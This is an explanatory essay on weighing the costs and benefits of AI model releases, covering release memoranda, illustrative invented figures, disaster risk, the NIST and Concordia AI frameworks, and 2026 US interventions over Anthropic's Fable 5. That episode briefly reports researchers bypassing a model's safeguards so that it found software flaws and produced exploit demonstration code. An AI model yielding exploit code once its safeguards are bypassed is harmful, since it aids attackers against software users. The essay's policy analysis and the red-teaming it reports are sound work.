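Courts judge a release after someone has been hurt, but a developer can write down its reasons beforehand, counting both the harm a release might cause and the help people would lose without it. Commey proposes doing this in a release memorandum. It would state the period the decision covers, list the groups affected, and give each group's chance of having the capability with and without release. It would also give the evidence for what each group would do with the capability and list the events that would reopen the decision.

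Commey also wants assessors to give separate figures for security benefits, the benefits of wider access, the developer's profit and the harm to outsiders. One net figure could hide that a company gained 50 and outsiders lost 40.

### Filling in the memorandum

Suppose a developer has trained a general model that is also good at finding software flaws. The developer could publish the weights now, host the model for six months and then publish them, or host it indefinitely. All the figures for this model are invented.

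The developer should compare the best version of each option. Commey suggests, for example, that a host could offer identified incident responders an emergency mode, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Without such a mode, hosted access looks worse for defenders than it needs to.

The next entry is an access table, which gives the chance that a member of each group can use the model, or an equivalent, a year from now.

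| Group | If hosted | If published now | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 95% | 100% | Sales records and the list of blocked countries |
| Hospitals whose data can't leave the building | 30% | 60% | A survey of their hardware and staff |
| Volunteer software maintainers | 50% | 90% | Applications, refusals and waiting times |
| A foreign intelligence agency | 80% | 100% | Attempted thefts, rivals' releases and secret intelligence |
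| Small-time fraudsters | 10% | 70% | Ban records and tests of the model without its safeguards |

Publishing raises the intelligence agency's chance of access by 20 percentage points and the fraudsters' by 60, so an argument only about foreign spies would miss most of the change. To estimate the harm, the developer also needs to know what people do with the model. If there are 1,000 fraudsters, publishing gives access to 600 more of them. If each causes an extra $20,000 of losses, the total is $12 million. The memorandum should give the source of the $20,000 figure, because an estimate from police records deserves more trust than one from a meeting.

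The period an account covers also matters. A staged release and indefinite hosting could look identical over the first six months, because the developer hasn't published the weights yet. An account that stopped there would miss the harm from the published weights and most of the benefit.

Commey names four events that should trigger a review: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. Tse and colleagues also propose that developers repeat the affected tests after a material change to the model's training, tools or form of release. A host can respond to a review by tightening access. A developer that has published the weights can only change its plans for the next model, warn people or help pay for defences, so it should arrange those responses in advance.

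### Six missing measurements

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured. The methods in the right-hand column are suggestions for filling the gaps.

| Unmeasured quantity | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute | Hire teams to reproduce the capability from rival models, and combine the results with intelligence on theft |
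| How long defenders need, at what cost, and whether they may legally use it | Ask a sample of hospitals and maintainers to complete a set task without the new model, and time them |
| How long access takes to become working protection | Record when each defender gets access, tests a fix, ships it and sees users install it |
| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and the harm they would do | Test novices on harmless versions of the work, and compare fraud and insurance claims before and after releases |
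| How much wider participation adds to defence, and whether a model makes attack or defence cheaper | Admit eligible maintainers by lottery, and price matched attack and repair tasks |
| How often hosts refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether the data stays private | Submit the same incident records to every host, time the appeals and check where the data goes |

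Hosts could measure their refusal rates within weeks. A lottery for early access would take longer, but it would give much better evidence of whether access helps than comparing the companies a developer chose with those it left out. Suppose 400 open-source projects qualify and the developer has room for 200, so it picks 200 at random and admits the rest six months later. If 60 of the early projects fix all their serious flaws in those six months and only 40 of the others do, access probably helped, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50.

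Attackers who could not act without an easy release are the hardest group to measure. They leave few records, and a rise in fraud after a release may have other causes. Trials with novices are also limited, because people in a laboratory lack a criminal's patience and motives. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, adds that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical. An honest memorandum would give a wide range for this group.

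### Who gains and who bears the harm

The developer can now fill in a total for each group. The figures below are in millions of dollars over three years, compared with keeping the model internal, and exclude rare disasters for now. "Victims" are people who suffer from misuse and gain nothing from the model.

| | Publish now | Stage | Host indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 20 | 45 |
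| Users | 130 | 85 | 40 |
| Defenders | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Victims | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| **Total if all groups count equally** | 110 | 105 | 85 |
| **Total if victims' losses count 1.5 times** | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| **Total if victims' losses count 3 times** | −10 | 25 | 45 |

With the same estimates, publishing is best if the weight on victims' losses is below 1.25, staging is best between 1.25 and 2, and hosting is best above 2. Two people who agree on every fact about this model could therefore still disagree about releasing it, because they weight those losses differently.

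Economists who count every dollar equally usually argue that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here they could, since users gain 130 from publishing and victims lose 60. But victims of AI misuse often can't find anyone to pay them, and theoretical compensation doesn't help them. Giving their losses a higher weight is one way to allow for that. If a levy on hosting companies covered half of the losses, a weight of 1 on that half and 3 on the rest would average 2, and staging would tie with hosting.

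The extra weight has to apply to losses prevented as well as losses caused, because many of the people whom defenders protect never use the model either. If the defenders' row consists entirely of losses that such people avoid, it deserves the same weight as the victims' row. With a weight of 3 on both rows, publishing is worth 50, staging 105 and hosting 85, so hosting loses the lead it had when only the victims' losses got extra weight. Weighting only those losses builds a preference for restriction into the sum.

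Improving an option can matter as much as changing the weight given to each group. If an emergency mode raised the defenders' gain under hosting from 20 to 30, hosting would tie with staging at 85 when victims' losses are counted 1.5 times.

### Disasters too rare to measure

Now suppose that publishing the weights has a 0.1% chance of leading to an attack that costs $10 billion, or 10,000 in the table's units. The expected cost is 0.1% of 10,000, or 10. Suppose also that staging halves the chance, because the wait exposes half of the dangerous cases, and that hosting eliminates it.

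If all groups count equally, publishing is best when the chance is below 0.1%, staging when it is between 0.1% and 0.4%, and hosting when it is above 0.4%. The developer can't tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance, so it could measure everything else in the account perfectly and still not know which option to choose.

Experience won't soon show how likely a release is to cause a disaster. Fifty comparable releases without one would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the chance is below about 6% per release. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such releases, and the models would have changed long before then.

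Another approach is to break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. NIST observes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable group tries, 20% that it gets the materials, 10% that the model makes the difference between failure and success, and 10% that nobody stops the attack. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of disaster. But if each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.006% to 1.6%, a range wide enough to support any of the three verdicts.

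Breaking the risk into steps is still useful, because it shows where someone could reduce it. If better screening by suppliers halved the chance of getting the materials, it would reduce the risk as much as staging does in this example, without making users wait.

### Disasters of closed release

Hosting models can also lead to unlikely disasters. A government could seize a company's models and use them against its opponents, an executive could abuse them, or thieves could take the weights. If hospitals and banks all depended on one service, a single failure could stop them all at once. Commey's model includes such losses, but its baseline sets them to zero while giving immediate open release a penalty of at least 0.38 units. In his wider simulation, controlled access is the best policy in 25.8% of settings when these losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% when they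 are in the highest quarter.

For the invented model, a 0.1% chance that hosting leads to a $10 billion abuse of power would lower hosting's total from 85 to 75. The chance of a catastrophic attack would then have to exceed 0.6%, instead of 0.4%, for hosting to beat staging. This ignores the six months in which the staged model is also hosted, which would slightly increase staging's risk.

Nobody can measure the chance that power will be abused any better than the chance of a catastrophic attack, and some of the harm, such as an unfair election, has no obvious monetary value. But leaving the risk of abuse out of the account treats it as zero. Anyone who counts a speculative disaster among the harms of openness should also count one among the harms of control, and vice versa.

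### Expected value or a fixed limit?

A developer that weighs expected value can accept a small chance of disaster if the benefit is large enough. A developer that uses a precautionary threshold rejects any option whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, however large the benefit. If the limit were a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the developer would reject a release with a 0.2% chance of that loss, even if users gained $1 billion and the expected loss was only $20 million.

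There are good reasons for the limit, even though it looks wasteful. Averages are a sensible guide for someone who makes many separate bets and can survive losing any of them. But a single loss of 10,000 might destroy the institutions society would need to recover, even if society could absorb a thousand losses of 10. A limit set in advance is also harder for a company to argue away than an estimate, since a company that wants to release a model can nearly always find more benefits to add. The case for a limit is strongest with open weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

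Limits are also imperfect, because someone still has to decide which side of the line a model is on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately well-resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that required proof of safety would have kept that model and most of its successors off the market. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

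Small risks also add up across releases, even if the risk of each one is limited. If 100 releases each carry a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%.

The sensible compromise is to set fixed limits only for losses that society couldn't recover from and to use expected value for everything else. The limits should apply to hosting and internal use as well as to open weights. If every option exceeds them, the developer has to choose the least dangerous one.

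### What Concordia AI and Z.AI propose

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI, set thresholds for open-weight models by judging four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the developer considers |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and who can oversee them |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to well-funded teams, as well as accidents and faults in the model |
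| Enabling capability | What a well-resourced group could make the model do after retraining it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm |

A model counts as dangerous when its capability, the threats and the environment together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues conclude that open weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model, because a host can screen out some users and monitor the rest.

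The framework has three strengths. It requires developers to consider the most dangerous version of the model that someone else could make. It covers four kinds of user, from people who download a ready-made bypass to teams with resources like the developer's. It also includes resilience, so governments get credit for better defences.

But it covers only half of the account. Tse and colleagues list many benefits, including research, privacy and the spread of power, and tell developers to weigh the added benefit against the added risk, but they don't explain how. The invented model would probably land in their yellow zone, which calls for restricted or staged release. Staging leaves its users 45 worse off than publishing now, and none of the four dimensions measures that loss.

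The threshold is a "holistic judgment" with no scores, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their list of harms because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than proprietary release does. That is a reasonable limit for a guide to open weights, but it means readers can't use the guide to compare open release with the dangers of hosting. Z.AI also helped write the framework, which presents the release of the company's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

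### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST's second draft, published in January 2025, covers deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Its seven voluntary objectives range from identifying the risk and protecting the model against theft to monitoring misuse and disclosing what the developer has done. The draft applies to the additional risk a model creates. NIST revised it to be more useful to open developers.

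The most useful part of the guidance for a release account may be its list of seven reasons why the figures will be uncertain. For instance, a model that does well on one task may fail at a related one, and attackers may already have tools that suit them better. A developer could put these warnings beside its own estimates. The guidance also assigns work to cloud companies, hosting platforms, outside auditors and others, which makes sense because a developer can't see most of what happens after a release.

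NIST's guidance doesn't weigh costs against benefits, and NIST didn't intend it to. Accidental harms are outside its scope, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) pointed out that it also doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. A developer could meet all seven of its objectives without asking what users would lose if the model were withheld.

NIST also seems never to have finished it. Public comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* has since listed the draft as "processing consultation".

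### How the US government decided in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that brought the government into release decisions. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days also harm security, because they delay access for defenders among those partners.

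The order expressly creates no licence or permit, but ten days later the government stopped a release. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

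Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

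If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. A senior official gave the government's side in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's response to problems with the release.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

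OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The company complied on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Critics on both the left and the right saw a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. The complaint in Axios' *AI+ Government* is about case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

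None of these decisions seems to have been based on a published account of benefits and costs. The tests are classified, and the Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to release it. Officials may have weighed the costs in private, but outsiders can't tell.

Even a rough public account would have helped. Anthropic said the shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million of them valued Fable 5 at 10 cents a day more than the next best model they could use. Losing it for 19 days would cost them $190 million. To justify that cost, the shutdown would have needed to reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack by at least 1.9 percentage points. The reduction was probably far smaller if Anthropic's tests were sound, but it might have been larger if officials had secret evidence of a worse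 flaw. In that case, they could have published a range for the reduction without describing the flaw.

They could also have compared the shutdown with leaving the model on sale while Anthropic built the classifier, or with giving the company time to set up nationality checks. A memorandum written before the launch could have stated what sort of bypass would justify withdrawal. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed a scale that scores a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it.

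### Who should keep the account

The developer knows the model best but has a stake in the result. In the invented example, it earns most by hosting the model, although society gains most from publishing it if everyone counts equally. The developer could get the answer it wanted without lying, by comparing the release with a convenient alternative, counting effects over a short period or giving victims a low weight.

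A government can see secret intelligence and has less reason to care about the company's profit, but it has other interests. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly treats one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court review, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override the restriction. Anthropic likewise thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, though it has just lost its main product for political or technical reasons and so has an obvious interest in clear rules.

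Neither holds all the evidence in any case. Commey divides it among five kinds of decision-maker. For example, cloud companies and hosts can count refusals and banned users who return, maintainers know how long repairs take, and regulators can collect reports of incidents. So the developer could write the first draft, and an independent body with security clearance could check it, add what the others know and publish everything except the details an attacker could use. Someone should also speak for future victims, who currently have no representative. Many American states pay an advocate to represent households when electricity companies ask to raise their prices, and a release review could do the same for future victims.

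The same body could check the predictions a year later. If a developer expected its model to enable 50 extra frauds a month and the best later estimate is 200, readers should trust its next forecast less. The same applies if a developer predicted serious harm from open weights and kept its model hosted, but a rival released the weights of an equivalent model and no serious harm followed.
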